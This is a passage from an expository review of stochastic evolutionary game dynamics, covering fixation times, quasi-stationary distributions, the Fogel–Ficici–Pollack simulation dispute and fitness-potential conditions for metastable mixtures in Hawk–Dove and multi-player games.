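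Antal and Scheuring call fixation fast if it takes fewer than the N(N − 1) steps expected under neutral drift, and slow if it takes more. They evaluated the exact formula for about 50,000 random games at each population size from 2 to 100. They conjecture from the results that fixation is never slow if selection opposes invasion by both mutants, and never fast if both fixation probabilities exceed 1/N. Tit-for-Tat and "always defect" satisfy the first condition in a population of ten. If the conjecture holds, a lone Tit-for-Tat player that takes over that population does so in at most nine generations on average.

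These times differ greatly between Hawk–Dove and its variant with b = 2, although the fixation probabilities are nearly the same. Dove is dominant in the variant, and Antal and Scheuring's approximation gives a fixation time of 4N ln N steps, or about 28 generations at N = 1,000. In the original game, a successful Dove takes around 10^35 generations to reach fixation.

### The barrier

To lose its Hawks, a population of 100 that starts at its balance point of 51 Hawks must have 51 more decreases than increases in their number. Selection works against this, because at every count below 51 a Hawk is fitter than a Dove, which makes an increase more likely than a decrease.

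The ratios g_i/f_i measure how unlikely this is. From one Hawk to 50, they multiply to about 0.00027. Going the other way, the ratios f_i/g_i from 52 Hawks to 99 multiply to about 0.0000015. In a large population each product shrinks like e raised to −N times an integral:

- toward all-B: the integral of ln(f(x)/g(x)) from 0 to x*;
- toward all-A: the integral of ln(g(x)/f(x)) from x* to 1.

Each integral is a *barrier* per individual. In Hawk–Dove, f(x) is 4 − 3x and g(x) is 3 − x. The barrier is 0.080 toward all-Dove and 0.141 toward all-Hawk, and their difference is the 0.061 that determines which strategy is more likely to win. The barrier toward all-Dove is lower because rare Hawks have a smaller relative fitness advantage than rare Doves.

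The lower barrier is the κ in the table, so the time to absorption grows roughly as √N·e^(0.080N) steps:

| N | e^(0.080N) | Mean time from half Hawks, in steps | In generations | Same start, neutral, in generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 88 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 1.8 million | 18,000 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10^34 | 7.5 × 10^37 | 7.5 × 10^34 | 690 |

Every 29 additional individuals multiply the exponential factor by ten. At N = 1,000, converting steps to generations only divides a number around 10^37 by 1,000, so the choice of unit hardly matters. A mixed population of bacteria that divide every 20 minutes would still last about 3 × 10^30 years.

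The lower barrier also governs how long Hawks take when they win, even though the barrier to all-Hawk is higher. A population at the mixture can leave through either end, and at N = 100 it is about 90 times as likely to end in all-Dove as in all-Hawk. A run ends in all-Hawk only if it reaches that end before it reaches all-Dove, so these runs can't last much longer than the others.

The updating rule also changes the barrier. Under the local comparison rule, with selection as strong as the rule allows, both barriers in Hawk–Dove are 0.170. The mixture is still half Hawks, but at N = 100 the exponential factor rises from about 3,000 to 24 million.

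### The large-fluctuation calculation

The exact formula works only when a single count describes the population and changes by at most one per step. Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, used the WKB method, which physicists expect to extend to more complicated processes. The method comes from quantum mechanics and is named after Wentzel, Kramers and Brillouin. For a coexistence game, it has four steps.

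1. Assume that the population soon settles into a long-lived distribution around x*, the quasi-stationary distribution, from which probability leaks slowly into the two pure states.
2. Away from the ends, write the probability of a share x as e^(−N·S(x) − S₁(x)) and substitute it into the balance equation for the process. The largest terms give S, whose rise from x* to either end is the barrier. The next largest give S₁, which corrects the factor in front of the exponential.
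3. This approximation breaks down when one strategy is nearly gone. There, solve a simplified balance equation directly, and match its solution to the first one where both are valid.
4. Add the rates at which probability leaks from one A-player to none and from N − 1 to N. The mean absorption time τ is one divided by this total.

The result has the form √N·e^(κN) and includes the constant in front. Assaf and Mobilia compared it with numerical solutions of the full equations for a game with a = 0.1, b = 0.7, c = 0.6 and d = 0.2. They varied N at w = 0.2 and w = 0.7, and varied w at N = 100 and N = 200. The curves agree closely throughout. A similar test with the local comparison rule also succeeded.

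For Hawk–Dove, their formula gives about 39√N·e^(0.0797N) steps. At N = 100 this is 1.1 million, compared with the exact 1.8 million. Most of the gap comes from the self-interaction correction, which they leave out because it does not change the qualitative behaviour. The correction changes each fitness ratio by only about 1/N, but the barrier is a product of about N/2 of these ratios, so the effect does not vanish in large populations. Including the correction raises the constant from 39 to 57 and brings the formula within 7% of the exact time.

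In this approximation, the chance that the mixture still exists after time t falls as e^(−t/τ), so the standard deviation of absorption times is about equal to their mean. At N = 100, one population in ten loses a strategy within about 1,900 generations, and half do within about 12,000. Traulsen and Hauert likewise warn that mean times in coexistence games average over a very broad distribution.

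Assaf and Mobilia also report separate "conditional" times for A and B, each defined as one divided by the rate at which the mixed population reaches that pure state. These times differ enormously, which seems to contradict the equal-time result, but each is the mean wait if the population could end only in that state. For all-Hawk at N = 100, that wait is about 1.6 million generations. Runs that actually end in all-Hawk still take about 18,000 generations on average.

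As with fixation probabilities, the diffusion approximation becomes unreliable in large populations. For Hawk–Dove, it underestimates how long the mixed population lasts by a quarter at N = 1,000 and by a factor of about 20 at N = 10,000. Assaf and Mobilia find that the approximation is reliable for rare events like the loss of one strategy only if w is much smaller than N^(−1/3).

### When the exponential does not show

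The exponential growth in a mixture's lifetime has little effect until κN is well above 1. In Hawk–Dove at N = 10, κN is only 0.8, and the mixture lasts a third longer than it would without selection. Assaf and Mobilia's formula requires N times each barrier to be large, so it does not apply to this case or, more generally, when Nw is small.

For weak selection that still satisfies this condition, they obtain simple expressions for the barriers. With D = b − d + c − a, these are equivalent to

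wD(x*)²/2 toward all-B and wD(1 − x*)²/2 toward all-A.

For fixed w and D, the barrier is proportional to the square of the distance between the mixture and the nearest pure state, so an equilibrium at 10% has a barrier 1/25 as high as one at 50%.

The next table gives the lower barrier at full strength of selection for several coexistence games, and the population size at which e^(κN) reaches 1,000:

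| a, b; c, d | x* | κ | N needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4; 3, 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 34 |
| 1, 4; 2, 3 (Hawk–Dove) | 0.50 | 0.080 | 87 |
| 1.9, 1.1; 2, 1 | 0.50 | 0.014 | 500 |
| 99, 102; 100, 101 (Hawk–Dove, baseline 100) | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 2,800 |
| 2.9, 4; 3, 1 | 0.97 | 0.00055 | 12,600 |

The first and last games belong to a family with parameter *a* that Antal and Scheuring studied. They found that as *a* approaches 3, the exponential growth appears only at increasingly large *N*, and that in small populations fixation can even be faster than in the neutral case. Under the replicator equation, all five games have stable coexistence, but in the last one a population of several hundred has almost no protection against losing B.

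Some mixtures have no barrier to the loss of a type. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, study Hawk–Dove populations with three types, each of which plays Hawk with a different fixed probability. Suppose two types play Hawk less often than the equilibrium frequency and one plays it more often. The population quickly reaches the equilibrium frequency of Hawk play, but many combinations of the three types produce that frequency, and under the replicator equation the population stays at whichever one it reaches. In a finite population, the mix drifts at random among these combinations until one of the two types that play Hawk less often disappears, on a timescale of N generations. The remaining two types lie on opposite sides of the equilibrium, so selection maintains both, and the time until one is lost grows exponentially with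 N.

The number of interacting populations also matters. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) measures how long simulated Hawk–Dove play stays near the mixed equilibrium. This time grows exponentially with N in a one-population game but only logarithmically in a two-population version.

### Networks

The models so far assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Assaf and Mobilia (2012) study a coexistence game on networks in *Metastability and anomalous fixation in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*. In these networks, most individuals have few neighbours and a few hubs have very many. The share of individuals with k neighbours falls as k^(−ν), so a smaller ν means larger hubs. At each step, the model picks a random link, and if the two individuals it connects play different strategies, one may replace the other.

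They find that under weak selection of strength s, the logarithm of the mean fixation time grows as follows:

| ν | ln(time) grows as |
|---|---|
| above 4 | sN |
| 4 | sN/ln N |
| between 3 and 4 | sN^((2ν−5)/(ν−1)) |
| 3 | s√N·ln N |
| between 2 and 3 | sN^((ν−2)/(ν−1)) |

For ν up to 4, the time a mixed population lasts grows more slowly than exponentially with N. Mathematicians call this growth *stretched exponential* when the exponent is a power of N. At ν = 2.5 the exponent is N^(1/3), so a population 1,000 times as large has an exponent only ten times as large. Growth is slower because hubs make the population behave like a much smaller one. Hubs also strengthen the pull towards the mixture, but not enough to compensate.

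Simulations with 400 to 4,000 individuals agree with these predictions, and the same pattern appeared under several other updating rules. The derivation relies on weak selection and on comparing each individual's payoff with a population-wide average, but it shows that even a large mixed population may not last long if a few individuals have most of the connections.

### Changing environments

A mixture can also end because the game changes. Ashcroft and colleagues let the environment switch at random between a coexistence game and one in which both pure states are stable. In their sample run, the mutant takes over while the second game is in effect.

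Simulations with 50 individuals confirmed the exact equations for the mean times. The more time the environment spends in the second game, the sooner a successful mutant takes over. The time still grows exponentially with N when coexistence conditions prevail, but when they are rare, the number of generations grows more slowly than N.

Conditions that make mutants more likely to take over do not necessarily make them take over faster. In related games with several players, *Sojourn times and fixation dynamics in multi-player games with fluctuating environments* (2016) finds that mutants eventually take over more often under one pattern of environmental switching, but that more takeovers happen within the first few thousand steps under others.

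Environments can also change the size of the population. Because the lifetime of a mixture grows exponentially with N, a population is most likely to lose a strategy when it is smallest. A Hawk–Dove population of 50 keeps its mixture for roughly 500 generations. A population that alternates between long spells at 1,000 and long spells at 50 should therefore lose a strategy after about 500 generations at 50, however long it spends at 1,000.

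Recent work on such bottlenecks mostly concerns two strains, one of which always grows faster, so it does not measure how long a mixture lasts. Asker and Swailem (2025), in *Fixation and extinction in time-fluctuating spatially structured metapopulations*, study groups of cells linked by slow migration, whose carrying capacity switches between a high and a low value. In their model, the mean fixation time does not always rise or fall steadily as the switching becomes faster. *Dynamics of fluctuating populations in multi-state switching environments* (2026) allows many carrying capacities instead of two. The slower strain's chance of taking over is exponentially small in a constant environment, but this no longer holds in a fluctuating one.

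### Populations whose size depends on the game

In the Moran process every birth comes with a death, so the population stays the same size whether it consists of Hawks that injure each other or peaceful Doves. Huang, Hauert and Traulsen (2015), in *Stochastic game dynamics under demographic fluctuations*, let the population size vary. Individuals in their model reproduce and die at constant rates. They also compete in pairs, and a higher payoff means a lower risk of death, so the payoffs determine how many individuals the environment can support.

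All-A and all-B are no longer final states in this model, because either population can still die out. The only final state is an empty population. Random fluctuations always lead to it eventually, but the expected time rises rapidly with population size. In a coexistence game, extinction usually happens in two stages. One strategy disappears first, typically the rarer one, and the other then fluctuates around a new population size until it dies out too.

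Huang and colleagues' snowdrift example shows why total population size can be a poor guide to how long a mixture lasts. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0.05 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 0.5 and the defector earns 1.5. The replicator equation predicts an equilibrium with 47% cooperators. In their model, the same payoffs lead to about 964 cooperators and 18 defectors, because defectors who meet each other rarely survive. The population has nearly 1,000 members, but the mixture ends if the 18 or so defectors die out by chance. The cooperators then return to about 1,000.

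Strong randomness in births and deaths can change the type of game. *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large* (2022) finds that when this randomness exceeds a threshold, a snowdrift game behaves as if both pure states were stable. The game then has no stable mixture, so no barrier keeps the population mixed.

Fluctuating population size can also promote indefinite coexistence instead of fixation in coexistence games, according to a 2017 result by Ashcroft and colleagues cited in McAvoy (2018). The proof that absorption is certain assumes a finite number of mixed states, so it does not cover a population that can grow without limit, which has infinitely many. If the barrier to fixation rises fast enough as such a population grows, it may never lose either strategy.

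## The population before absorption and the dispute over simulations

A Hawk–Dove population of 100 keeps both strategies for about 18,000 generations on average. The ordinary long-run distribution can't predict the mixture during that time, because every population eventually loses one of the strategies. Probabilists therefore look only at the populations that are still mixed. If we start with a million copies of a population and discard each copy as soon as it loses a strategy, the number of copies keeps falling, but the distribution of Hawk numbers among those that remain settles into a fixed shape, called the *quasi-stationary distribution*.

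### An eigenvector and its eigenvalue

The probabilities of moving between mixed states form a matrix Q, with Q_ij = P(i → j) for i and j from 1 to N − 1. The first and last rows add up to less than 1, because a population with a single Hawk or a single Dove can become pure on the next step.

Let the row vector α hold the probability of each mixed state. One step later the probabilities are αQ, and whatever is missing from their total has gone to the pure states. The distribution is quasi-stationary if the surviving populations are spread out exactly as before, which means that

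αQ = λα

for some number λ. In the language of linear algebra, α is a left eigenvector of Q and λ is its eigenvalue. The entries of α add up to 1 and those of αQ add up to λ, so λ is the probability that a population drawn from α is still mixed after one step. The absorption rate is therefore 1 − λ per step, and the chance of surviving t steps is λ^t.

A matrix of this size has up to N − 1 eigenvalues, but only one gives a usable distribution. Méléard and Villemonais (2011), in *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes*, reproduce Darroch and Seneta's proof of this from the 1960s. If the process can get from any mixed state to any other and isn't periodic, the largest eigenvalue has an eigenvector with all positive entries, and this is the only quasi-stationary distribution. The distribution of surviving populations converges to it from every mixed starting point. *Quasi-stationary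 distributions for randomly perturbed dynamical systems* (2011) applies the result to evolutionary games and uses the replicator equation to describe where the distribution concentrates when the noise is small and baseline fitness is high.

### Four individuals

In a Hawk–Dove population of four, the Moran process has three mixed states:

| Hawks now | 1 Hawk next | 2 Hawks next | 3 Hawks next | Pure next |
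|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/12 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 7/32 | 1/2 | 9/32 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3/16 | 5/8 | 3/16 |

The three middle columns are Q. Its largest eigenvalue is 0.885, and the matching eigenvector gives probabilities of 0.258, 0.356 and 0.386 to one, two and three Hawks. A population with one Hawk loses it with probability 1/6, and a population with three Hawks loses its Dove with probability 3/16. The probability of absorption in one step is therefore 0.258/6 + 0.386 × 3/16 = 0.115, which matches 1 − 0.885. Starting from this distribution, the mixture lasts 8.7 steps on average. Hawks take over 63% of the time, because the loss of the last Dove accounts for 63% of the absorption probability.

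The distribution converges quickly. After five steps, 64% of populations that start with two Hawks are still mixed. Of these, 26% have one Hawk, 36% have two and 38% have three. Each share is within a percentage point of its quasi-stationary value.

*Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* uses a related distribution that is easier to calculate. It removes the pure states, so a population about to lose a strategy stays where it is. With four individuals this gives 26%, 30% and 44%, which is noticeably different. In a large coexistence game the two distributions are nearly the same, because the population would almost never have taken the forbidden steps. The function S in Assaf and Mobilia's calculation then describes the shape of both. S works like a landscape on which every solution of the replicator equation runs downhill, and in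 a coexistence game its lowest point is x*.

### Settling must be faster than absorption

A quasi-stationary distribution exists for every game under the Moran process, including games without stable coexistence. In the Hawk–Dove variant with b = 2, where Dove dominates, the few copies of a large population that are still mixed after a very long time have only three Hawks on average. The distribution describes these mixed populations correctly, but nearly all copies are all-Dove by then.

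The distribution describes a typical population only if the population settles into it well before absorption. The second-largest eigenvalue of Q, λ_2, measures how fast it settles. Write λ_1 for the largest, and turn both into decay rates:

ρ_1 = −ln λ_1 and ρ_2 = −ln λ_2.

The chance of still being mixed eventually decays at rate ρ_1. Any remaining trace of the starting point decays at rate ρ_2, but the survivors themselves are dwindling at rate ρ_1, so among them the trace fades at the difference, ρ_2 − ρ_1. *The principal spectral gap for birth–death processes with a strong Allee effect* (2026) proves that, in its models of populations that need a minimum size to grow, this difference is the best possible rate of convergence for populations conditioned never to die out. Méléard and Villemonais compare the two rates:

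- If ρ_2 − ρ_1 is much larger than ρ_1, the population settles first and is absorbed much later.
- If ρ_2 − ρ_1 is much smaller than ρ_1, absorption usually comes first, and the quasi-stationary distribution is hardly ever seen.

When the rates are similar, the starting point matters too. Méléard and Villemonais illustrate this with a population whose size wanders at random until a catastrophe, equally likely at any size, destroys it. The settling rate is 0.098. With a catastrophe rate of 0.001, the population comes within 0.05 of its quasi-stationary probabilities while it is almost certainly still alive. With a rate of 0.5, it gets that close only when its chance of being alive has fallen to about 3 in 10 million.

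For the games used here, the rates per generation are:

| Population | Absorption, ρ_1 | Settling, ρ_2 − ρ_1 | Settling ÷ absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk–Dove, N = 4 | 0.49 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Hawk–Dove, N = 10 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 3.7 |
| Hawk–Dove, N = 100 | 0.00006 | about 0.2 | several thousand |
| Neutral, large N | 2/N | 4/N | 2 |
| Dove dominant (b = 2), large N | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

A Hawk–Dove population of 100 settles well before absorption, so Assaf and Mobilia's assumption that it settles first is safe. A population of ten is a borderline case. Six is the most likely number of Hawks, but its probability is only 14%, and about 16% of surviving populations have only one Hawk or one Dove left. In the neutral case, all mixtures are equally likely among surviving populations, and a larger population doesn't settle any faster relative to absorption, because both slow down in proportion.

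### The Fogel simulations

The best-known dispute about finite Hawk–Dove populations began with simulations by David Fogel, Gary Fogel and Peter Andrews. They asked whether an ESS, which assumes an infinite population and average payoffs, predicts anything about populations where neither assumption holds. In *On the instability of evolutionary stable strategies* (1997), they concluded that it may not, "even when the conditions correspond closely with the infinite population model". They extended the simulations to small populations in *On the instability of evolutionary stable strategies in small populations* (1998), varying the strength of selection and how thoroughly individuals mixed. They again found that an ESS may explain behaviour poorly, even with relatively weak selection and persistent mixing.

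The fullest account of the set-up comes from two critics, Ficici and Pollack (2000), in *Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies*. The payoffs were:

| | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | −25 | 50 |
| Dove earns | 0 | 15 |

These payoffs put the mixed equilibrium at 7/12 Hawks, or 58.3%. The first experiments, which two of the three authors published in 1995, used populations of 60, 600 and 6,000 in which everyone met everyone else. The experiments used *truncation selection*, which sorts the individuals by payoff, discards the worse half and replaces it with copies of the better half. Every run started at 7/12 Hawks and moved away from it.

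In one version the payoffs were random. When two Hawks fought, one got 50 and the other −100, and when two Doves met, one got 40 and the other −10. The populations of 60 and 600 fluctuated chaotically or went through a series of short-lived cycles, while the population of 6,000 became all Hawk. A second version added slight mutation and gave much the same results. In a control without randomness or mutation, the population immediately became all Hawk.

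Later experiments used *roulette-wheel selection*, which is the Wright–Fisher process with fitness taken from a game. These populations did stay mixed, but the share of Hawks differed from 7/12 by a statistically significant amount.

### Ficici and Pollack's reply

Ficici and Pollack argue that the truncation experiments show little about the effect of population size. If Hawks make up 55% of the population, which is below the equilibrium of 7/12, they earn more than Doves and fill the top half of the ranking. The next generation is then all Hawks, as it would be in an infinite population. At exactly 7/12, all individuals earn the same, and the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties. In other work, they found that truncation in an infinite Hawk–Dove population can produce all Hawks, cycles or chaos, depending on the fraction of individuals it replaces.

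This objection is decisive for the control experiment but only a likely explanation for the noisy ones. Ficici and Pollack suspect that the population of 6,000 became all Hawk because its many encounters averaged out the noise and made it behave like the control, but they did not rerun the experiment.

They object that Fogel and colleagues tested the results of the roulette-wheel experiments against the wrong number. Individuals did not play against themselves, so Hawks and Doves had equal payoffs when there were 7N/12 + 2/3 Hawks, and the test should have used that number instead of 7N/12.

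To isolate the effect of random sampling, Ficici and Pollack ran their own roulette-wheel simulations and let individuals play against themselves, which removes this shift. They added 26 to every payoff to keep fitness positive. Each run started at exactly 7/12 and lasted 2,000 generations, and they did 100 runs at each population size. They also calculated the expected share of Hawks from the transition matrix, without simulation. The t-values below measure the distance between the observed mean and each prediction in standard errors:

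| N | Observed mean share of Hawks | t against 7/12 (0.58333) | Calculated share | t against calculated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.57817 | −16.09 | 0.57801 | 0.49 |
| 120 | 0.58068 | −11.99 | 0.58076 | −0.33 |
| 300 | 0.58230 | −6.72 | 0.58232 | −0.13 |
| 600 | 0.58286 | −5.31 | 0.58283 | 0.40 |
| 900 | 0.58298 | −4.47 | 0.58300 | −0.21 |

Ficici and Pollack also found a statistically significant deviation at every population size, even without the shift from self-exclusion. But the deviation was tiny, predictable, and always in the same direction.

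They describe their calculated share at generation 100 as an excellent approximation to the limit as time goes to infinity. This is a mistake, because they observe in the same paper that the population must end up all Hawk or all Dove, and the limit is the probability that it ends up all Hawk. They calculated the average over the long mixed phase, which is very nearly the mean of the quasi-stationary distribution. The simulations measured the same average, so the numbers agree.

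### Why the average is not x*

Selection always favours whichever strategy is below its equilibrium share, so it seems natural to expect the population to average x*. But that only settles the direction of selection on each side. The average also depends on its strength. In Ficici and Pollack's game the mechanism works as follows:

1. Each new generation is a random sample. On average the sample has exactly the share of Hawks that selection calls for, so sampling has no bias of its own. It does keep knocking the population away from 7/12, in both directions.
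2. Selection brings it back at different speeds. From ten percentage points below the equilibrium, it adds 4.1 points in the next generation on average. From ten points above, it removes 4.9.
3. The difference comes from average fitness. Hawks and Doves differ in payoff by 6 in both cases, but average fitness is 36.7 below the equilibrium and only 26.7 above it, where there are more fights. The same payoff difference is therefore a larger relative advantage when Hawks are common.
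4. Deviations below 7/12 last longer than deviations above it, so the average over time falls below 7/12.
5. The average stops moving when the upward and downward effects of selection cancel over the whole distribution. The population as a whole must sit slightly low for the weaker upward pull to balance the stronger downward one.

In 2000 Ficici and Pollack supported this by counting how many generations the deterministic model takes to return to equilibrium from each side. They later used a Markov model to prove the general result that a finite population produces a distribution that balances the asymmetry in selection, and that the mean of this distribution is generally not the point where the strategies have equal fitness.

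The size of the shift follows from a short calculation. Let G(x) be the average change in the share of Hawks over one generation, let r be the rate at which selection shrinks small deviations from x*, and let σ² be the variance of the share. Expanding G to second order around x* and setting its average to zero gives

mean − x* ≈ G″(x*)σ²/(2r).

The mean falls below x* if the curve bends downward there and stays at x* if the curve is straight. For Ficici and Pollack's game, r is 0.452, G″ is −0.782 and σ² is about 0.347/N, so the mean should fall below 7/12 by about 0.30/N. That is 0.50 percentage points at N = 60 and 0.033 at N = 900. The simulations gave differences of 0.52 and 0.035 percentage points.

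The shift is about 0.3 of a Hawk at every population size. It partly offsets the effect of self-exclusion, which raises the balance point by 0.67 of a Hawk. In a version of the game with the same baseline but without self-play, the average should therefore be slightly *above* 7N/12.

In the Moran process with a = 1, b = 4, c = 2 and d = 3, the two effects happen to cancel. Payoffs are equal at N/2 + 1 Hawks, but the asymmetry in selection lowers the average by one Hawk, so a large population averages almost exactly N/2. An observed average of one half therefore doesn't show that fitnesses are equal there. Under the local comparison rule, selection is equally strong on both sides of one half, so the average stays near N/2 + 1.

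### Removing the noise

Ficici and Pollack also tried *stochastic universal sampling*, a selection method that James Baker designed for genetic algorithms. It spins a wheel with N evenly spaced pointers once, instead of spinning a wheel with one pointer N times. If a strategy is expected to have 35.4 offspring, it gets either 35 or 36. With this method, a population of 61 stayed as close to 7/12 as whole numbers allow, and the mean in a population of 100 did not differ significantly from 7/12.

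Ficici and Pollack take this as evidence that the infinite-population dynamics can persist in a finite population if the selection method is suitable. They can, but the method achieves this by removing most of the randomness that distinguishes finite populations from infinite ones. It even prevents absorption in this game, because a lone Hawk or a lone Dove has above-average fitness, so it is due more than one offspring and always gets at least one. In nature, a well-adapted animal can still die before it breeds. Ficici and Pollack make no biological claim for their method and present the work as a contribution to the study of evolutionary algorithms, where a programmer can choose how reproduction works. Fogel and colleagues were asking about animals, so roulette-wheel selection is the more relevant test for their question.

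### Three departures from the replicator equation

The two sides disagreed partly because "the population deviates from the ESS" can mean that the average share of Hawks differs from x*, that the share at a given moment differs from its average, or that the population loses a strategy.

A significance test on run averages detects only the first. The t-value of −16 at N = 60 corresponds to an error of half a percentage point, and it is large because 100 long runs measure the mean precisely. With enough runs, any nonzero shift becomes significant. Fogel and colleagues were right that the infinite-population value is not the exact average, but it is an extremely good approximation in Ficici and Pollack's roulette-wheel simulations.

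In the same population of 60, the share of Hawks typically fluctuates around its average by 7.6 percentage points, about 14 times the shift in the mean. As N grows, the shift shrinks as 1/N but the fluctuations shrink only as 1/√N, so at N = 900 the fluctuations are more than 50 times the shift. A field biologist would need around 800 independent counts of a population of 60 to notice that the average share of Hawks was not 7/12, but only two or three to see that the share doesn't stay at 7/12.

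Neither side's roulette-wheel results measure absorption. Ficici and Pollack's runs began at the equilibrium, and even at N = 60 the nearer pure state, all Hawk, is more than five typical deviations away. Their runs of 2,000 generations were long enough to estimate the mean of the mixed phase but far too short to estimate how long it lasts. A population can have an average almost equal to x* and still be likely to lose a strategy soon. In the Hawk–Dove population of ten, populations that still contain both strategies average 5.3 Hawks, but starting from that distribution, the mixture lasts only about seven and a half generations.

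## Whether fixation probabilities reveal a mixed equilibrium

A large Hawk–Dove population moves to about half Hawks long before either strategy dies out, whether it starts with 30% Hawks or 70%. The starting share no longer matters by then, so Hawks should have the same chance of taking over in both cases. A graph of that chance against the starting share of Hawks should be flat except near the ends, where a rare strategy may die out before the population reaches the mixture.

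Chalub and Souza base a test on this idea in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025, revised in July 2026). They look for a plateau in the fixation probability, at a height between 0 and 1, that remains as the population grows. They find that most stable mixtures of the replicator equation have no such plateau. In two-player games, none do except at x* = 1/2.

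### The fitness potential

Their main tool is the *fitness potential*,

V(x) = −∫ [f_A(y) − f_B(y)] dy, from y = 0 to y = x,

where f_A and f_B are again the average payoffs. As the share of A increases, V falls where A earns more than B and rises where B earns more. The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − x)V′(x), so the population always moves downhill on the graph of V. Stable mixtures lie at the bottom of valleys and unstable ones at the top of hills.

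In Hawk–Dove, V(x) = x² − x, which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and has its minimum, −1/4, when half the population plays Hawk. Under weak selection, V has the same shape as the function S in Assaf and Mobilia's calculation.

### Fixation from any starting mixture

The exact formula for the Moran process adds up products of the ratios g_i/f_i. If selection has a small strength w, the logarithm of each ratio is about w(f_B − f_A), which is wV′(x). Multiplying the ratios from the first A-player up to a share x therefore gives about e^(NwV(x)), and replacing the sum by an integral gives A's chance of taking over from a share x:

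φ(x) = ∫₀ˣ e^(NwV(y)) dy / ∫₀¹ e^(NwV(y)) dy.

Chalub and Souza let w shrink as N^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, so that Nw still grows with the population. Their error term for the integral formula is of order Nw², which tends to zero only if α is greater than 1/2.

The slope of φ shows where plateaus can occur. Define an average of V that gives the most weight to its highest values:

⟨V⟩ = (1/Nw) ln ∫₀¹ e^(NwV(y)) dy.

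The slope of φ at x is then e^(Nw(V(x) − ⟨V⟩)). Without selection, the slope is 1 everywhere. With selection, it is greater than 1 where V is above ⟨V⟩, and when Nw is large it is close to 0 where V is clearly below ⟨V⟩. As Nw grows, ⟨V⟩ approaches the maximum of V, so φ makes nearly all of its rise from 0 to 1 near the highest peak of V, or near several peaks if they are equally high.

### Essentially metastable states

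Chalub and Souza call a stable mixture at the bottom of a valley an *essentially metastable state* if, for every sufficiently large Nw, the stretch around it where V is below ⟨V⟩ exists and contains neither pure state. They present the definition as an extension of ESS_N to mixed populations. Other stable mixtures may have a plateau at moderate population sizes, but it disappears as N grows.

Their main theorem gives a simple condition. Let G(V) be the difference in height between the two highest peaks of V, where an end counts as a peak if V falls away from it. Leaving aside degenerate cases, such as a potential that is level at one end,

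an essentially metastable state exists if and only if G(V) = 0.

If one peak is higher than all the others, then in the limit φ rises only there, from close to 0 on its left to close to 1 on its right. The pattern is the same as when one strategy dominates if the peak is at an end, and the same as when both pure states are stable if it is in the interior. If two peaks tie for the highest, φ can rise in two steps, with a plateau between them.

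### The one-half condition

For a two-player coexistence game, the potential is

V(x) = γ[(x − x*)² − (x*)²], with γ = (b − d + c − a)/2.

V peaks at the two ends, where V(0) = 0 and V(1) = γ(1 − 2x*). These heights are equal only if x* = 1/2. If x* is smaller, the all-A end is higher, and B almost always takes over a large population. If x* is larger, A almost always takes over.

The table compares two games with γ = 1, one with its equilibrium at half A and one at a quarter. Selection weakens as w = N^(−2/3), and the entries are A's chance of taking over according to the integral formula:

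| N | Starting share of A | x* = 1/2 | x* = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 25% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 75% | 31% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 50% | practically 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 50% | practically 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 50% | 0.0001% |

At N = 1,000, selection is still too weak to erase the effect of the starting point in either population. At N = 1,000,000, the graph for the first game has a clear plateau at 50%. The graph for the second game is also flat over almost the whole range, as the original idea predicts, but at zero. It would look the same if B were dominant, even though A would then decline steadily instead of settling at 25%. *Fixation in large populations* had already found this pattern under weak selection and named it the "near one-half law".

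### Games with more players

V has the same value at x = 0 and x = 1 only if A's payoff advantage over B averages zero over that range. In a two-player game, the advantage changes linearly with x, so it averages zero only if it is zero at x = 1/2. When individuals interact in larger groups, the advantage can be nonlinear, and a large advantage for A over a short range of x can balance a smaller advantage for B over a longer range.

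For example, suppose groups of three play a game in which A earns 16 more than B when both other members play B, 10 less when one of them plays A, and 6 less when both do. The replicator equation has a stable mixture at 40% A. The three payoff differences add up to zero, so the two ends of V are equally high and the fixation probability still has a plateau. The plateau's height depends on how steeply V falls away from each end. As the population grows, the height approaches 6/(16 + 6), so A takes over from the mixture about 27% of the time even in very large populations.

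Three players are enough for any equilibrium strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, but not for one outside that range. To prove this, Chalub and Souza write V′(x) as (x − x*)p(x), where p is positive. If V(0) = V(1), x* must be the mean of a probability distribution whose density is proportional to p. In a three-player game p is linear, and a positive linear density on [0, 1] always has its mean between 1/3 and 2/3. In larger groups, p can have a higher degree, which lets it put more of its weight near one end. An equilibrium at 1/4 needs four players, and the number required grows without limit as x* approaches 0 or 1.

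In Chalub and Souza's own three-player example, A earns 9 less than B when both other members play B, 15 more when one plays A, and 9 less when both do. The replicator equation has an unstable mixture at 25% A and a stable one at 75%. The potential is V(x) = x(4x − 3)², whose highest peaks, both of height 1, are at x = 1/4 and x = 1. A population that starts below 25% A loses A. For starting points above 25%, they report a plateau in A's fixation probability at about 0.93.

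However, that height is not the large-population limit. The peak at x = 1/4 is rounded, with an effective width proportional to 1/√(Nw), while the peak at x = 1 is a sharp edge with a width proportional to 1/(Nw). The rounded peak therefore accounts for a growing share of the rise in φ as N increases. With their scaling, w = N^(−4/5), the integral formula gives a plateau of about 93% in a population of 100,000 and 98% in a population of ten billion, tending to 100% as N grows.

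The mixture at 75% still meets the definition of an essentially metastable state, because the peaks on either side of it are equally high. But the plateau stays strictly between 0 and 1 only if those peaks are also of the same kind, both at the ends or both in the interior.

### Duration gives a different answer

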